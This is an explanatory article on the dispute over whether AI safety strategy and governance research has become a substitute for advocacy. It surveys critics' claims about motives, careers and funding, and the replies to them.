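# The charge that strategy research substitutes for action in AI safety

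## Strategy research, action and the charge that one replaces the other

Strategy research in AI safety is the study of which goals and interventions would make the arrival of advanced AI go better, and which should come first. Much of it is governance research, which covers laws, institutions and company rules for AI. Activists who want to halt AI development charge that this work has become a substitute for action. They say that people who believe AI could kill everyone keep studying the problem because study is more comfortable than lobbying, protesting or leaving a good job. Accelerationists, who hold that companies should develop AI faster and that delay is a serious harm, complain instead that the work gives power to a small elite and favours inaction.

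The activists' charge conflates claims about motives, careers, budgets and the downsides of waiting. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

### What strategy researchers study

In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser used the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether an intervention would do good or harm on balance, as distinct from how much good it would do. Muehlhauser, who ran AI governance grantmaking at a large foundation, gave typical examples concerning "transformative AI", which he defined as software that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might make a catastrophe less likely, or it might move AI development to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster development might help, because economic growth makes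 politics less of a fight over fixed shares, or it might hurt, because it leaves less time to build and test safeguards.

Some of the work is more concrete. Muehlhauser's list of useful examples included data on semiconductor supply chains and proposals for how rival developers could cooperate. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, wanted someone to work out what infrastructure a government would need to enforce a pause and which warning signs should require companies to stop training larger systems, a task already close to drafting a law.

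Technical safety research is separate from strategy research. It is work on making AI systems behave as intended, or on catching them when they do not. Critics often target both kinds of research at once, but an argument against taking a technical job at an AI company may not apply to a policy analyst at a university.

### What the critics count as action

Dickens distinguishes policy research, where people "figure out what policies are good", from policy advocacy, where they "try to get policies implemented". Advocacy in this sense covers lobbying, briefing, campaigning and protest. Pause advocates, for example, campaign for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, participants at their 2026 gathering made signs, trained in lobbying, held meetings and protested.

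The critics also count acts that involve no campaign, such as saying in public what one believes in private, resigning, or refusing to work for a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models. In the discussion under *Safety researchers should take public stance*, one participant wrote that people at labs tend to be "a bit cagier and less blunt" than they should be, then set an example by calling the world's approach to AI development incredibly reckless. The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview with the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, includes the advice that people who care about AI safety should not take jobs at frontier labs. In November 2025 the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who had written that the technology might well destroy humanity's future, announced that he was joining the lab Anthropic. Elmore publicly commented "Sellout",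 according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*.

These last acts are all risky commitments, meaning public positions or acts that risk a person's job, funding, friends or reputation and are hard to take back. Action and risky commitment only partly overlap. A salaried lobbyist takes action every day at little personal risk, while a researcher who publishes a finding that offends her main funder risks her funding without lobbying anyone.

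Writers also dispute whether the critics' list is too short. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser credits most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples include export controls on chips, the draft code of practice under the European Union's AI Act and the network of government AI safety institutes. Drafting a standard inside a ministry is plainly action if the word means changing what decision-makers do, but looks much less like it if the word means public confrontation. Some of the disagreement in later sections arises because writers use the word differently.

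### The parties

PauseAI (2026) describes itself as an international citizens' movement that wants a pause on the most powerful AI systems until binding international safety standards exist. Elmore founded PauseAI US, a separate organisation, to educate the public and lobby for a treaty, as she explains in the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*. ControlAI is a non-profit that drafts bills, briefs lawmakers and runs media campaigns, according to its *About Us* page. It now seeks a global prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more powerful than people. The Center for AI Policy lobbied in Washington for AI safety legislation. One of its advocates drew on that experience in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts urging funders to move money from research to advocacy.

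On the research side, GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI and trains people for such work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded AI safety since 2015. Its leaders Berger and Oehlsen explain in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that they saw few obvious interventions in the early years, so they funded academic research, new institutions and training. They say they now also value national policy work and public awareness.

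No single organisation speaks for accelerationists in this dispute. They are concerned about the harm delay causes, for example when medical advances arrive too late for people now alive.

The parties are less sharply divided than the charge suggests. ControlAI employs policy researchers, and Muehlhauser's 2020 list of funding priorities already included advocacy for goals his team had come to think beneficial.

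### Substitute, complement, precondition

Research is a substitute for advocacy if more research leads people to do less advocacy, just as someone who orders a takeaway doesn't cook that evening. The critics mean something harsher, since a takeaway does feed the household. They hold that research takes the place of action without achieving what action would have achieved.

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes describe research and campaigning roughly as complements, each more valuable when the other is present. They think an international pause requires five things: a visible public mandate, agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course, political will in several major powers, a technical and legal framework ready for use, and the capacity to turn a sudden crisis into political action. They expect their own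 movement to help mainly with the mandate, the political will and the response to a crisis, and they leave the framework and the elite agreement mostly to policy organisations and credible experts. On this view, a campaign without researchers would win support but have no workable proposal to offer.

A precondition must be met before action can begin, but once it is met, doing more towards it adds nothing. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical research and AI governance, treats research as a precondition of good regulation. It argues that current regulatory proposals urgently need targeted technical work, and that badly designed rules could fail to make products safe while shielding large companies from competition. The critics mostly accept that research was once a precondition, but they dispute whether the field still lacks it. *An Activist View of AI Governance* grants that a new field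 needs some abstract research, but says this task is largely complete. Dickens considers both research and advocacy necessary, but thinks people now have at least some idea of how to regulate AI safety, so further research probably brings diminishing returns.

More than one of these relations can hold at once. A beginner may gain most from both a guitar and lessons but be able to afford only one this year. Similarly, research and advocacy can make each other more effective and still compete for the same grant.

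### The claims inside the charge

Distinguishing the claims is useful partly because they call for different remedies. A funder can fix a money problem with a new budget, but if researchers are avoiding something, new advocacy jobs will stay empty or go to other people.

One form of the charge is about motive and holds that research serves as an excuse. Elmore's *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* is addressed to effective altruists, whose movement looks for the most effective ways of doing good and includes many people in AI safety. She told them that they use "specific demands for rigor" to avoid asking whether a pause is the right option for them. For example, she said they stayed away from her protests and then cited the small turnout as a reason to dismiss the idea. A commenter who agreed with her wrote that the community's habits of rational debate had become "a substitute for effective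 social or political action". Another gave a more ordinary explanation, that people hold different estimates of how well a pause movement would work, how much safety work is possible inside labs and how likely a catastrophe is.

These explanations predict different behaviour. If researchers' choices depend on their estimates, those who come to share Elmore's estimates should begin to act as she does, even when this requires personal sacrifice. If their choices depend on comfort, they should keep calling for further study after changing their minds, and should demand more proof whenever the conclusion would require sacrifice. Even clear evidence of avoidance would not show whether the research itself was any good.

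The selection claim is that the field attracts people who enjoy research and then rewards them for doing it. This could be true even if nobody is avoiding anything. *An Activist View of AI Governance* partly blames the major funders, whose staff are mostly academic researchers and so, in its author's opinion, fail to see the value of advocacy. Hiring and grant records would support the claim if they showed weak research applications beating strong advocacy applications. The claim would be weaker if researchers moved readily into advocacy once posts opened, or if grantmakers with political backgrounds made much the same choices as academic ones.

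The displacement version of the charge is that research uses up people and money that would otherwise go to action. Dickens cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate that there are about three governance researchers for every advocate. That ratio can't settle the matter, because it doesn't show where the last researcher hired or the last million dollars granted would otherwise have gone. If a funder turned down promising advocacy to pay for more research from the same budget, that would be good evidence of displacement. Evidence against it would include research money that donors would never have given to a campaign, and advocacy groups that grew because researchers had supplied them with proposals and staff.

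The charge of **accommodation** is that research is shaped to suit the frontier labs. Connor Leahy, who now leads ControlAI's work in the US, and Gabe accused people in AI safety of hiding their belief that all progress toward human-level AI should stop, in order to keep their ties with labs and seem reasonable to politicians. They particularly objected to public praise for responsible scaling policies, in which a company sets out the safety conditions for building more powerful models. One reader replied that backing a second-best policy isn't deceptive, just as someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15.

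A modest proposal does not by itself show that its author is accommodating the labs. Better evidence would be that researchers say one thing in private and another in print, or that their conclusions soften as their links to the labs grow closer. The claim would look weaker if researchers with no such links reached the same conclusions, or if those with links regularly published findings that cost the labs money.

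One claim is that waiting is a choice in favour of the default, meaning what happens if the person or body deliberating does nothing. This is trivially true in one sense, because the labs keep building while others think. The dispute is over whether the default is bad enough, and further research helpful or unhelpful enough, to settle whether anyone should wait. Dickens would ideally spend 10 to 20 years developing the field before campaigning for whatever policies it agreed on, but doubts that there is time. The claim would be supported if options closed during the period of study, or if research repeatedly left decisions unchanged. Evidence against it would include cases where further study showed that a popular proposal would have done harm, while the chance to act remained open.

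People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. *AI pause will likely backfire* places it on those who want a moratorium, since societies do not pause most new technologies. Pause advocates place it on the companies.

The accelerationists' claim about elite control and inaction needs the most careful wording, because accelerationists and pause advocates mean different things by "inaction" and have different elites in mind. Pause advocates use "inaction" to mean letting the labs carry on, while accelerationists use it to mean failing to build and use the technology. PauseAI objects to decisions by "a handful of developers", whereas accelerationists have in mind the funders, researchers and officials who would decide how fast those developers may go. *AI pause will likely backfire* raises a related worry, that the global bodies needed to enforce a pause would increase the risk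 of permanent tyranny, but it doesn't address the effects of deliberation.

Evidence that a few like-minded people determine which options governments consider would support the accelerationists. Real disagreement among the people whom the main funders support would count against this, and Berger and Oehlsen report that they have funded groups whose papers gave conflicting evidence on whether AI helps people make biological weapons. The accelerationists would also have support if deliberation tended to end in delay whatever the merits of the case. Strategy research that recommended faster development would be evidence against that, and Muehlhauser's list of open questions at least allowed for such a recommendation.

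## Whether research is a way of avoiding costly commitments

Gabriel Alfour, who designed ControlAI's programme of briefing lawmakers about extinction risk, has made the fullest version of the charge about motive. His February 2026 post, *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, lists the options for someone who worries that AI could kill everyone. An investor can put money into Anthropic. An engineer can join a lab's safety team or, if that feels like a conflict of interest, an organisation that tests the labs' models. A policy specialist can join one of the many think tanks that, according to Alfour, almost never mention extinction plainly to politicians. A philanthropist can fund any of these. Alfour calls this a "series of unfortunate coincidences", since none of these options requires telling lawmakers or the public about the danger and what it would take to prevent it.

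He calls the source of the coincidences "the Spectre", a process, about a decade old, in which fear, self-interest, ties to AI companies and a taste for over-clever plans keep producing alternatives to plain speech. He concedes that each alternative is intellectually defensible, and thinks this is why the process is so effective. The people who choose one feel they are being professional. He says he knows this from experience, because ControlAI began with short campaigns on other subjects, including deepfakes, before it concentrated on superintelligence.

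Holly Elmore makes a more personal version of the charge in *Holly Elmore's Quick takes* (2025), which describes "a serious courage problem" among effective altruists and the fear she saw in people's eyes when they considered opposing AI companies. This is consistent with her charge that demands for rigor serve as an excuse, since any sign of incompetence in her group would let people stop thinking about a pause. She also has a point about her small protests, because low turnout partly reflects the community's shunning of them. Still, a mass movement has to attract people from well outside that community, and small crowds suggest that hers hasn't yet done so.

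Nate Soares makes a milder complaint in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned of extinction from AI. Soares thinks that people who already talk to politicians about AI do it too timidly, and that listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief.

In an earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) reported that people around her had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing AI without much thought. They argued that rivals abroad would win the race, worldwide coordination was hopeless, regulators would not understand the technology, and campaigning would alienate friendly researchers at AI companies. She separately listed motives that she considered "less endorsable". Some people hoped to live long enough to enjoy what AI might bring. Others hated to side with Luddites,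 loved the intellectual problem of building minds, or disliked getting in the way of someone else's project. Grace drew both lists from conversations and impressions in her own corner of a large community, so they don't show how common any of these motives was.

### The argument in premises

Alfour doesn't set his argument out formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. The work that people in AI safety choose in place of blunt public warning almost always spares them a cost.
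2. If they were choosing on merit, such a regular pattern would be unlikely.
3. So they are mostly not choosing on merit.

The first premise has some support. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field whose discussions long took place in private, among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach. Esben Kran, a technical researcher who replied to Elmore, wrote that the policy professionals he meets are "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause, though he invited insiders to correct him. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, complains of a culture of "caginess" and "soft-pedaling" around the field's largest funder.

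But Alfour chose the examples, and his own post contains a large exception. The document he most often shows lawmakers is a public statement on extinction risk signed by leading academics and the heads of AI companies. How hard a commitment is also differs from person to person. An organiser who likes crowds may enjoy a protest and dread a year of statistical work, and campaigning can be a salaried job among like-minded colleagues.

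The critics also disagree about how much people risk by speaking plainly. Elmore says she lost a job and a community because of her work for a pause. Soares argues that plain speech is well received. At one dinner he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official, and the boldest claim they made was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years, was a bigger worry. When Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky sought endorsements for a blunt book about extinction, they approached about seven national security professionals, and five gave strong praise. Soares admits that this evidence is partly filtered, since most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. If he is right about audiences, though, some people who hold back have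 overestimated the risk, and evidence can correct that mistake without anyone becoming braver.

The second premise is weaker. It depends on how often honest people would produce the same pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that avoidance would produce it nine times in ten. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that avoidance was the cause should become 90 per cent confident if honest choice would produce the pattern one time in ten, but only 60 per cent confident if honest choice would produce it six times in ten.

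There are good reasons to think the second case is closer to the truth. One is that people have different skills. A commenter on Alfour's post thought that a good physicist entering the field should probably study the inner workings of AI models, a good economist should study AI's effects on the economy, and good speakers should talk to politicians. The commenter added that campaigners benefit from past research, because without it labs could say that nobody had tried to make the technology safe. Another reader looked up one of the British politicians who had backed ControlAI and found that his speech on superintelligence drew heavily on experiments by an organisation that tests models. Working at such an organisation is one of the career choices Alfour mocks in his list.

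Another reason is that costly commitments are by definition hard to take back. Someone who is sincerely unsure whether a public campaign would help or harm has grounds for trying something reversible first, so at least for a while they would make the same choice as someone acting out of cowardice.

The coincidences are also related. If most people in a field believe that talk of extinction makes politicians stop listening, that belief alone would explain why the investor, the engineer and the policy specialist all choose something else. The belief may well have been wrong. Alfour says that experts warned him not to raise the subject, and he cites the 112 British lawmakers who have since supported ControlAI's campaign. That would show that the experts made a bad forecast, but people make bad forecasts even when they have nothing to gain from them.

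Even when someone clearly benefits from a choice, the benefit doesn't show why they made it. Joe Collman made this point in reply to an earlier essay in which Alfour and Connor Leahy accused people in AI safety of lying for personal gain. Collman wrote that if the first step on the path most likely to save the world happened to bring him a million dollars, taking it would not prove that he did it for the money. He thought overconfidence was enough to explain many of the cases Leahy and Alfour had in mind.

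### Better evidence of avoidance

Grace's strongest observation is about a double standard. People she knew had spent many years on the extraordinarily ambitious technical project of designing a safe and godlike AI, and its difficulty had only made them keener. Many of the same people then dismissed a slowdown because it would be difficult. This is stronger evidence than Alfour's list because it compares how the same people treated two hard problems.

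An innocent explanation for technical people's focus on research is that they are better at mathematics than at diplomacy. Grace partly anticipates this in her essay. She objects to people saying "we" when they decide that a plan is unworkable, as if only the AI safety community could carry it out. If campaigning would damage that community's friendships with AI researchers, people outside it could campaign, and someone inside could at least talk to those campaigners. Lacking diplomatic skill is a good reason not to lead a campaign, but it doesn't excuse people from considering whether anybody should.

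Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Elmore that he had struggled a lot with courage, especially at the company. He thought AI companies had made it uncool to say that racing ahead might well kill everyone, and that money, status and peer pressure affect even people who think they are immune. His account of himself is credible because he gains little by admitting this, but it can't show how many others felt the same.

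Some testimony also points the other way. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ recalled that she once had "a very similar rant" to Leahy and Alfour's, then became more sympathetic to people working with government after she moved to Washington. Her change of mind could mean that she learned how policy works or that she absorbed her new colleagues' caution.

Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for the idea that doing one good thing makes people feel freer to skip the next. A researcher who spends all day on AI risk might therefore feel that she has already done her part. Early experiments seemed to show the effect, but later attempts to repeat some of them failed, and the average effect across studies appears to be small, especially after allowing for journals' preference for positive results. Most of the experiments also involve minor choices a few minutes apart,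 so they are weak evidence about choices made over a career.

### What a motive says about a conclusion

Even if people often do strategy research to avoid committing to a campaign, the campaign might still be a bad idea. Similarly, a man who is afraid of flying may be right when he tells his family that a certain airline has a poor safety record, and they can check by looking it up.

Grace assesses the arms-race argument on its merits, whatever people's reasons for liking it. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to build. A player loses one unit by building, but a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, so each is always better off building. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which each player loses ten units. The expected results are then as follows.

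| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | you lose 6 | you lose 1 |
| **You hold back** | you lose 10 | you lose nothing |

The best choice is now to copy the other player. If the chance of disaster were much lower, racing would again be the better choice whatever the other player did, and if it were much higher, racing would never be the better choice. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up and uses the model only to show that the case for racing is far from obvious. Her reasoning applies equally to someone who loves building AI and someone who is terrified of it.

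Motive matters more when listeners can't check the reasoning, as with much strategic advice. For example, the claim that politicians will not listen to talk of extinction rests on private meetings and personal judgement, so anyone outside those meetings has to take the adviser's word for it. Listeners then have reason to ask what the adviser would lose by giving different advice. They also have reason to ask who decided which evidence to collect and when to stop, because a person can steer an inquiry towards a comfortable answer without saying anything false.

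One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay proposed that people require unusually high confidence of themselves before doing something that is normally wrong but benefits them. Campaigners should apply this rule too, because their income and standing may depend on the belief that campaigning works.

### When every objection counts as avoidance

Near the end of his post, Alfour addresses readers who want to object that ControlAI's results hold only in Britain, or that signing a statement is not the same as regulating. He grants that these are fair questions, but asks those readers to consider why they thought of them first.

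One commenter objected that the signatures were weak evidence that ControlAI's method worked better than other people's, and that Alfour needed strong evidence if he was going to treat everyone who worked differently as being in the Spectre's grip. Alfour disputed the commenter's reading of the post, then suggested that the commenter had "simply got triggered" and should pause.

Nothing could count against this argument. Someone who makes it can take agreement as confirmation, objections as symptoms of avoidance, and good work of another kind as one more defensible alternative to commitment. The theory might be true, but in this form it doesn't help a funder or colleague make the distinction they need, between someone who is avoiding a commitment and someone who has thought about it and disagrees.

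In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares is more careful with a similar dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded that a slightly milder one might have survived. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a young industry, because nobody who expected extinction would ask for annual reports. He acknowledges that they had each taken the same events as support for what they already thought, so the events could not settle the dispute.

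The friend later said that the endorsements for Soares's book were "slightly breaking" the friend's model of what Washington would accept, but still doubted that a bolder bill would have done better in its day, which is how someone with an honest estimate would respond. Critics could test the charge of avoidance by asking researchers to say beforehand what would change their minds about campaigning, then watching what they do when it happens.

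Eric Neyman, a researcher who replied to Leahy and Alfour, wanted a stricter rule. He thought nobody should allege bad faith without very strong evidence, because people who treat each other's words as calculated moves can no longer find out the truth together. Neyman disclosed that he worked for one of the people the essay had criticised. But a community that followed his rule rigidly would find it hard to discuss its own incentives at all. Talking about a pressure that affects everyone, as Kokotajlo did, avoids most of this problem.

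### Tactical silence

The argument about silence in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) is harder to dismiss, because the main part of it doesn't depend on motives. Leahy and Alfour say they repeatedly encountered the same line of thought. People who follow it think that stopping progress towards human-level AI would be great but is infeasible, so they push for what is feasible. They believe that sounding extreme would make others take them less seriously on the feasible proposals, so they are tactical about what they say, without telling outright lies.

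They object that audiences draw conclusions from what experts leave out. If most of those who would like a stop never say so, the few who do look like a fringe, and it becomes harder for the next person to join them. Leahy and Alfour say this had already happened to them, and that people had repeatedly told them they held a minority view within AI safety, because so many others publicly supported milder policies.

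They call such silence lying, whatever the intention. Many readers objected to the word, and a follow-up post, *On lies and liars*, complains about people saying that lies of omission are not lies. The silence has the same effect on listeners whether or not it is called lying. Eli Tyre, who had interviewed policy people while evaluating grants, disputed the original essay's framing but agreed with almost all of its content. He had the impression that many people in AI governance say only things they believe but leave out other beliefs that sound too strange. For example, they might argue for regulation because AI could help someone make a biological weapon, without mentioning those other beliefs.

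Concealment is difficult to prove in a particular case. Commenters discussed a Senate hearing at which a senator asked Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, about apocalyptic risks from AI, and Matheny replied that he didn't know. One commenter, Arthur Conmy, at first thought Matheny was answering a question about timing. After others examined the exchange in detail, Conmy agreed that Matheny seemed to have avoided the subject of risk. Another commenter, Ben Pace, considered this hiding rather than lying.

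Leahy and Alfour also said that anyone who believed a saner world would stop AI development could easily prove them wrong by writing that down. They singled out Paul Christiano, whose work on responsible scaling policies they blamed for making continued development look safe. Christiano answered that he had never hidden his views. He had often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, usually adding that this would be costly and politically hard, and so would probably need clearer evidence of danger. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he would "absolutely" press a button that stopped AI development for 50 years, but he thought a general pause imposed by governments would be bad policy. He compared it with climate change, where he thought scientists had helped by saying that the risk was real, but pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy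 had hurt the cause.

Hubinger's answer weakens the case for reading silence as cowardice, since a person can sincerely want something to happen and still think it a mistake to campaign for it. It doesn't address the complaint about misleading people. Someone who hears only that he opposes campaigning will be wrong about what he wants to happen, and he needed only two sentences to state both views.

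### Honest differences

On another forum, where the same essay appeared under the names Leahy and Gabe, a reader asked whether most people at the organisations it criticised actually held the views they were accused of hiding. The reader worried that if they did not, the new standard of honesty would turn ordinary disagreement into "secret dishonesty".

Several replies suggest that at least some of the disagreement is real. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher friendly with many of the groups under attack, put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 35 per cent, though he warned that he hadn't thought hard about the number. He doubted that a pause on training larger models would help much if chips and software kept improving. He preferred halting most production of advanced chips, but thought this would be extremely hard to arrange. He also believed that well-designed scaling policies, enforced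 by a regulator, could bring the risk below 5 per cent. Seth Herd reported hearing from most serious people in the field that AI development should be shut down entirely, that this can't be done, and that trying and failing could make extinction more likely, so they don't know what to advocate in public. A commenter on Alfour's post said that stopping AI thoroughly would require controls on hardware, software and perhaps private life, and did not want to give such powers to governments they already distrusted.

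When a commenter cited the researcher Carl Shulman as someone who thought a pause would increase the risk, Elmore replied that Shulman had meant only pauses by one side, and that people's wish to read him otherwise was "telling". The commenter then quoted Shulman at length as saying that a pause would achieve more later, when AI was more dangerous, and that an early voluntary pause might use up the political will for a later one. Shulman preferred to spend effort on safety research and on helping governments supervise the labs, though he said he might think differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers. Elmore was right that Shulman's objection was narrower than the commenter had first suggested. But Shulman had also given specific reasons against campaigning early, and these deserve an answer regardless of what his admirers want to believe.

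Critics can also misjudge what their opponents think. Bensinger read a short review by the philosopher Will MacAskill of Soares and Yudkowsky's book and thought MacAskill was fairly content with how the labs were doing. Another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, told Bensinger that this was badly wrong. As Shlegeris understood it, MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5 per cent, considered that far too high, and thought the companies reckless. Bensinger thanked him for the correction. Bensinger follows these debates for a living and still mistook a less pessimistic forecast for complacency, so other critics have probably mistaken such forecasts for cowardice.

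Muehlhauser, whose employer has funded much of the field, has answered the charge in his own case. Yudkowsky had suggested that milder statements about extinction owe a lot to what people feel able to say "in polite company". Muehlhauser replied that he has believed since 2010 that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone probably dies or is left severely disempowered, though he is less sure when he gives weight to other people's opinions. He thinks his difference with Yudkowsky comes mainly from disagreement about how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technology arriving in poorly understood circumstances, and much less from social pressure. He also wants people who hold the starker view to argue for it loudly and repeatedly.

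This is a funder's account of his own motives, so it can't settle what they are. But he does state on record the sort of alarming belief that such people are accused of hiding. His account leaves open why one person with that belief campaigns and another makes research grants. A difference in confidence about the catastrophe can't explain this, because someone who thinks that everyone will probably die has almost as much reason to act as someone who is certain of it. Doubt about whether campaigning works could explain it, and Muehlhauser has that doubt. He thinks public argument can achieve only a limited amount while the evidence of danger is unclear and AI failures have killed so few people.

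## Whether careers and temperament favour research

Even if everyone in AI safety were honest and brave, the field could end up with far more researchers than campaigners, because people tend to do work that suits them, that they have learned to do and that someone will pay for.

Even a modest advantage for research at each career stage can produce a large imbalance. Suppose 60 of every 100 newcomers would rather do research than advocacy, and they are one and a half times as likely as the other 40 to succeed at each of three stages: getting a training place, a first job and a grant. Among the people who get all three, researchers would outnumber advocates by about five to one.

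### Who joins the field

Most people with a rigorous understanding of catastrophic AI risk are computer scientists or philosophers, according to Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy and wrote *An Activist View of AI Governance*. The computer scientists noticed the danger in their own work, and the philosophers recognized it by asking which problems could do the most harm. Green-Lowe says few people in either group have much political experience. Computer scientists seldom run for office, and those who work in government usually have technical duties.

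The early plan for dealing with the danger also suited technical people, because it gave mathematicians plenty to do but left little for natural organisers. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a 2026 interview, Elmore recalls asking why nobody was talking to the public. People told her that the subject sounded too weird and that they had better fix the problem themselves.

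Green-Lowe also thinks the best advocates are typically extroverts who enjoy getting to know lots of strangers and can quickly tell what they are feeling. He considers these traits uncommon among people who have chosen advanced research, with its long hours of reading and writing alone. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from an organisation that advises on socially useful careers, likewise says the field has attracted analytical thinkers who gravitate to research. It warns that anyone who would hate tailoring a message to people with different views probably wouldn't enjoy advocacy.

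Nobody appears to have tested the claim about temperament. Green-Lowe offers it as an observation, and the career guide draws on conversations with people in the field. Surveys of effective altruists ask about studies and jobs, but testing the claim would require giving the same personality questionnaire to AI safety researchers and advocates, ideally before they chose their careers, since years of lobbying might make people more outgoing. The claim also has obvious exceptions. Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, and 80,000 Hours names Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Kokotajlo as experts who campaign alongside their research.

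### Training, status and the next job

MATS, a non-profit fellowship, is a well-known way into AI safety research. *Applying to MATS* describes the summer 2026 programme, in which most fellows worked for 12 weeks on an independent research project, with a research plan and a poster presentation as the usual milestones. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page describes a stream with mentors from Anthropic. The stream's projects usually lead to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author, and its fellows often go on to Anthropic, OpenAI or the research group Redwood Research.

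Someone who completes such a fellowship has a publication, a well-placed mentor and friends who do research. Another research job is the easiest next step, even for someone who has nothing against politics. A would-be lobbyist has had fewer places to start. One advocate counted more than ten programmes that prepared people for AI safety research and none that led directly into advocacy.

Elmore says technical safety work has the highest status among effective altruists and is what many of them trained to do. *You can just leave EA*, by a former employee of Rethink Priorities, traces part of this to about 2017, when the Centre for Effective Altruism changed its approach to recruitment and the movement's messages began steering people into a handful of careers. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) says funders treat repetition as redundancy, although repetition is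 how people become convinced. This favours researchers, who get credit for new arguments, over lobbyists, who may need to make the same argument in many offices.

Research is also easier to evaluate than campaigning. A grantmaker can read a paper and ask other experts about it, but a good campaign can fail for reasons unrelated to its quality. Green-Lowe gives the example of two American initiatives in 2001, a patients' bill of rights and a guest-worker programme with Mexico, which politicians dropped after the attacks of 11 September. Donors to either cause lost their money through bad luck. When a campaign succeeds, several groups may claim the credit.

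Green-Lowe doubts that this makes research a better investment. He says a funder can count a paper's citations, but they are weak evidence of whether the paper made a catastrophe less likely. He also complains that funders never told him how many meetings with officials, press mentions or edits to legislation they expected for their money. Without such targets, grantmakers may default to funding work whose quality they feel able to recognise.

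### The people who judge the grants

In 2025 Green-Lowe looked into the backgrounds of these grantmakers at five large AI safety funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic Ventures, Longview Philanthropy and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He used LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies, and concentrated on governance staff where he could identify them.

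Green-Lowe counted someone as a political expert only if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job that involved persuading others to adopt a political position. Policy research didn't count, even at a Washington think tank. He counted unclear cases, and people with roughly two to four years of advocacy, as half an expert each, and people with about a year's worth of internships or side projects as 15 per cent of an expert. He then made a similar count of researchers.

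| Background | People or posts | Counted as political experts | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear political expertise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close calls | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minor political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

This gives 3.8 researchers for every political expert, but the figure depends heavily on five close calls, which included vacancies at Longview. The ratio would be about two to one if all five were counted as political experts, and almost nine to one if all were counted as researchers. Green-Lowe also set a lower bar for research than for politics by classing a few recent graduates as researchers because academia had shaped most of their experience. Still, researchers are well ahead on any of these counts.

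The census leaves out the outside advisers whom most of these funders consult at least occasionally. Green-Lowe thinks that many of these advisers, such as congressional fellows who have just moved to Washington, are too junior to help much, and that a grantmaker can ignore them without consequence. He isn't a neutral observer, since most of the big funders had turned his own organisation down. But he sent all five a draft a week before publishing, and several corrected errors.

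Green-Lowe argues that these backgrounds have led the funders astray. He believes he has ruled out the good reasons for funding more research than advocacy, so he concludes that the preference must come from the grantmakers' personalities, identities and relationships. The census can't support that conclusion by itself. Grantmakers with research backgrounds may well overrate research, but finding out whether they have funded too much of it requires examining the grants themselves.

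Funders might also have had doubts about particular advocacy groups. One funder told Green-Lowe that it had heard from third parties that his organisation was not a valuable funding opportunity. A reader pointed out that funders often have private information about applicants and strong reasons not to criticise them in public. A more informative test would be to give the same anonymised applications to grantmakers with political backgrounds and to those with research backgrounds, then compare their ratings.

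Some separate evidence suggests that the field has made a mistake. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI safety leaders identified advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. These are only opinions, but they concern what the field needs, which the census doesn't cover. They also suggest that working in a research-heavy field hasn't stopped its leaders from seeing the value of advocacy.

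### Elmore's protests and Carlsmith's new job

People choosing a career also notice what happens to those who campaign instead of doing research. Elmore was a leader in effective altruism for a decade, first as an organiser at Harvard and later at Rethink Priorities. She lost a job and a community because she campaigned for a pause, and in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* she likens that community to an extended family. When forum users voted on how to divide a pot of donations, she spent a great deal of time answering demanding questions and ranked well but received none of the money, although some donors who had read the discussion gave separately. Her organisation had a staff of three and a projected budget of $440,000.

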